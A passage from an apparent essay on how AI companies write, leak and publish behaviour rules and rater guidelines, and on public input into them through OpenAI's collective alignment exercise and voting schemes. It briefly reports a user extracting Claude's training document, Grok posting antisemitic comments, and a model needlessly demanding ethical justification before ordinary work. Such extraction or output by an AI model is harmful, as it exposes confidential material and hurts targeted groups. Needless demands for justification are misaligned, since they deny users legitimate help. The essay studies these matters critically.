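Scandals that discredit particular written rules may also be the strongest evidence for having written rules. Reuters could question Meta's standards because someone had written them down. If hundreds of raters had each slightly preferred flirtatious answers, there would have been no sentence for a journalist to quote or for Meta to delete. Once the standards were public, Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School could object that a company producing such material itself is different from a company letting users post it.

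Askell and colleagues say that clear rules for a chatbot are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to identify, and don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. These advantages also apply to rules for human raters. OpenAI says that published rules also limit how a company can change its policy, because it has to make any change explicit.

xAI publishes instructions that it gives to Grok, and over a holiday weekend in July 2025 it added one to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments, as Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* The timing doesn't prove that the new instruction caused the posts, and Grok's training probably contributed. But because the instruction was public, outsiders could see the change and ask about it. xAI's rules for its human tutors, by contrast,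 became public only because Business Insider obtained them.

Most rating guidelines are confidential, which considerably weakens the case for them, because people can contest a written rule only if they can read it. After a leak, Meta corrected its rules on children but didn't change other passages that Reuters had flagged. It declined to provide the new version, so outsiders can't check what replaced the deleted text. Willison (2025), in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, understands why Meta kept the document confidential but finds it frustrating, because such documents are among the best evidence of how a chatbot can be expected to behave.

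Anthropic's constitution leaked before Anthropic published it. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) describes how Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values. Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used the document in training. Users had therefore been talking to a model trained on rules they couldn't read, at least for the weeks between its release and January 2026, when Anthropic published the constitution.

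A company that keeps each rater's labels can search them for bias, so the other half of the argument, that nobody can correct scattered bias among raters, is too strong. But the company has to find a pattern in thousands of choices, and outsiders normally can't look for one because they don't have the labels. A written rule would be much easier for them to check if the company released it.

### Who answers for the result

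Suppose a chatbot gives slanted answers about a tax cut, and the company says independent raters preferred them. If the company's guideline had told the raters which answers to prefer, and managers had removed raters who disagreed, the company would be presenting its own decision as the raters'.

Coyne suggests calling this "responsibility laundering", after a similar idea that the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call "agency laundering". The company claims to rely on experts' knowledge or the public's authority, but keeps much of the control it would have if raters were only extending its designers' judgement. Some of the responsibility for harmful answers then appears to pass to the raters, although the company still has most of it.

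Coyne describes this as a risk but doesn't document any company doing it deliberately. OpenAI did roughly the opposite in 2022, when its researchers wrote that the model was aligned to their own preferences. Anthropic's account from the same year was less clear-cut, because its researchers discussed hard cases with the raters, which Coyne thinks diluted the raters' independent judgement.

A detailed guideline can make responsibility clearer if the company acknowledges it. Coyne points out that when raters only extend the designers' judgement, the developer remains responsible, which helps ensure that somebody answers for harm. Companies also have a fair claim to decide some matters themselves, such as a chatbot's tone, which Coyne argues is largely the developer's business because the developer owns the product and has a reputation to protect. On political questions, though, the same arrangement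 lets an arbitrary few people decide for everyone else, which Coyne considers elitist and paternalistic.

### What publication lets outsiders check

OpenAI argues that a public rule helps people tell whether surprising behaviour is a fault or a deliberate choice. In one of its examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. Under the rules, the model should write the plan without first demanding an ethical justification. If it does demand one, the user can point to the example and complain that the model isn't behaving as OpenAI intends. Someone who thinks the model should raise ethical concerns can criticise the rule itself.

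OpenAI has also released a set of test scenarios that cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible, so outsiders can check a model against the text. But outsiders can't tell from a failed test alone why the model failed. The company writes some rules up to three months ahead of what its models can do, and training can have unintended effects. A rater may also have misapplied a rule, or a confidential guideline may have contradicted it.

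Publication also creates a record of changes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the Model Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. The latest covers, among other things, how models should respond when a user's question rests on a false premise. If companies had kept a similar public record for rating guidelines, people could have seen Google's new rule on specialist prompts without a leak. Companies could still leave out examples that would help someone cheat or evade safety measures.

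People also have to be able to understand what a company publishes. Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude and preferred precision to accessibility. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* presents the criticism that if Anthropic thought the text was inaccessible to the public, it should have written a version people could use. OpenAI, by contrast, treats humans as the Model Spec's main audience.

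Publishing rating guidelines lets people criticise them, but those people have no power to change the guidelines unless the company asks for their views and acts on them.

### Asking the public

In Collective Constitutional AI, people outside the company chose the principles and a language model applied them. The aim was to have the rules written by a group with some claim to represent the public. Coyne notes that the model then extends that group's judgement instead of the designers'.

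A list of public principles still leaves much to decide. Buyl and colleagues took the conflicting statements about the common good and individual liberty from this project. Whoever ranks those statements or writes an exception to them makes a decision that the public hasn't made.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people to judge answers rather than write rules, then worked out what rules their choices implied. It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All could read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

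The exercise had four stages:

1. **Judging answers.** Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. They ranked four answers to each prompt, explained their ranking, scored criteria that OpenAI had written, and added criteria of their own.
2. **Comparing with the rules.** A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.
3. **Proposing changes.** Where the two rankings differed most, a model or a researcher suggested new wording.
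4. **Internal review.** OpenAI staff weighed the proposals against safety policy, product plans and risks that participants might not have considered.

On average, participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. If this figure counts pairs of answers, it is well above the 50% expected from random rankings. But it is an imperfect measure of support for the Model Spec, because some of the agreement may come from the ranking model's earlier training. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had previously been trained on data related to human preferences, which probably affected how it applied the rules.

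The average also obscures differences between subjects. People largely accepted the rules on honesty and fairness, and disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A company has the weakest claim to speak for everyone on these subjects.

OpenAI accepted some proposals and rejected or postponed others. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary by an AI software company, these were the main results:

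| What participants supported | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Political content for a broad or unspecified audience | Clarified the rules to allow it, whatever the topic |
| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Kept its restrictions, citing the risk of large-scale individual targeting |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Postponed a change until it had done more research and product work |

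According to OpenAI's release notes, the September 2025 version of the Model Spec included several improvements based on this exercise. The public influenced the rules, but the company adopted a clarification and held back the two changes that would have relaxed its limits most.

OpenAI may have been right to do so. A person ranking four answers to a single prompt has little reason to think about what would happen if a campaign sent millions of tailored messages. OpenAI points out that participants judged answers in isolation, without weighing such risks. But this is also a criticism of the exercise, because OpenAI could have told participants about the risks and asked them again.

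OpenAI also controlled nearly every other step. It chose the prompts, generated the answers and decided what the rankings meant. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views, which it lists as a limitation. It also says that changes to rules with higher authority are less likely to succeed, so public input has the least effect on the rules that users can't override.

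In Coyne's terms, the participants gave OpenAI evidence about what people want but had no authority over the result, because the company could reject it. Calling the exercise a public decision would overstate their role. OpenAI is fairly careful about this. It calls the work an early experiment and says that a process with many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy".

### Letting representative raters decide

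For political controversies, Coyne recommends making the public's answer binding. One example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but Coyne thinks the choice of whether to state it raises a question of democratic legitimacy.

The usual pool of raters is too small and unrepresentative to decide this for the public. Even a random group of 51 people would often, by chance, misjudge what a divided public thinks.

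| How the public is split | Chance that 51 people choose the minority's side | Chance that 1,001 people do |
|---|---|---|
| 52 to 48 | 39% | 10% |
| 55 to 45 | 24% | Under 0.1% |
| 60 to 40 | 7% | Under 0.1% |

A company couldn't afford to put every comparison to 1,001 people, but it could ask them about a few dozen contested rules. Ordinary raters or LLM graders could then apply the results. This combines two of Coyne's models without contradiction, because the large group has authority over the rules and the raters or graders extend its judgement.

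The company would still have to decide which questions count as contested and which answers to offer. That can be enough to determine the outcome. Suppose 51 people choose among three ways to handle a political question, and they fall into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 people | Answer directly | Present both sides | Decline |
| 17 people | Present both sides | Decline | Answer directly |
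| 17 people | Decline | Answer directly | Present both sides |

Two-thirds of people prefer answering directly to presenting both sides, two-thirds prefer presenting both sides to declining, and two-thirds prefer declining to answering directly. Condorcet discovered this kind of cycle in the eighteenth century. If the company holds a vote between two of the options and then a second vote between the winner and the third, the third option always wins. A manager who wants the chatbot to decline can first ask people to choose between the other two options. Answering directly wins that vote and then loses to declining.

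The manager in this example gets the result they prefer without writing a biased rule or falsifying a vote, even though every participant votes honestly and the group may represent the public perfectly.

Voters who understand the procedure can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If nine or more people in the first group vote in the first round for presenting both sides, that option wins both rounds, and the group gets its second choice instead of its last. Giving raters real authority therefore brings back the incentive to misreport that a detailed guideline removes. A single vote between two options avoids this, but the company would first have to drop one of the three.

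Majority votes can also override a minority that has much more at stake. Coyne mentions a proposal called jury learning, in which a model learns how each rater in the data tends to judge, and the developer chooses which groups decide and in what proportions. This can give more weight to, for example, the people whom an insult targets. It also makes the developer responsible for choosing the jury.

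None of these difficulties is unique to AI companies, and governments that hold referendums face most of them. A company could reduce its own influence by letting an independent body choose the questions, the options and the order of voting. The company could then publish all three with the results before training begins. It would also need to say in advance which decisions it would accept even if it disagreed with them.
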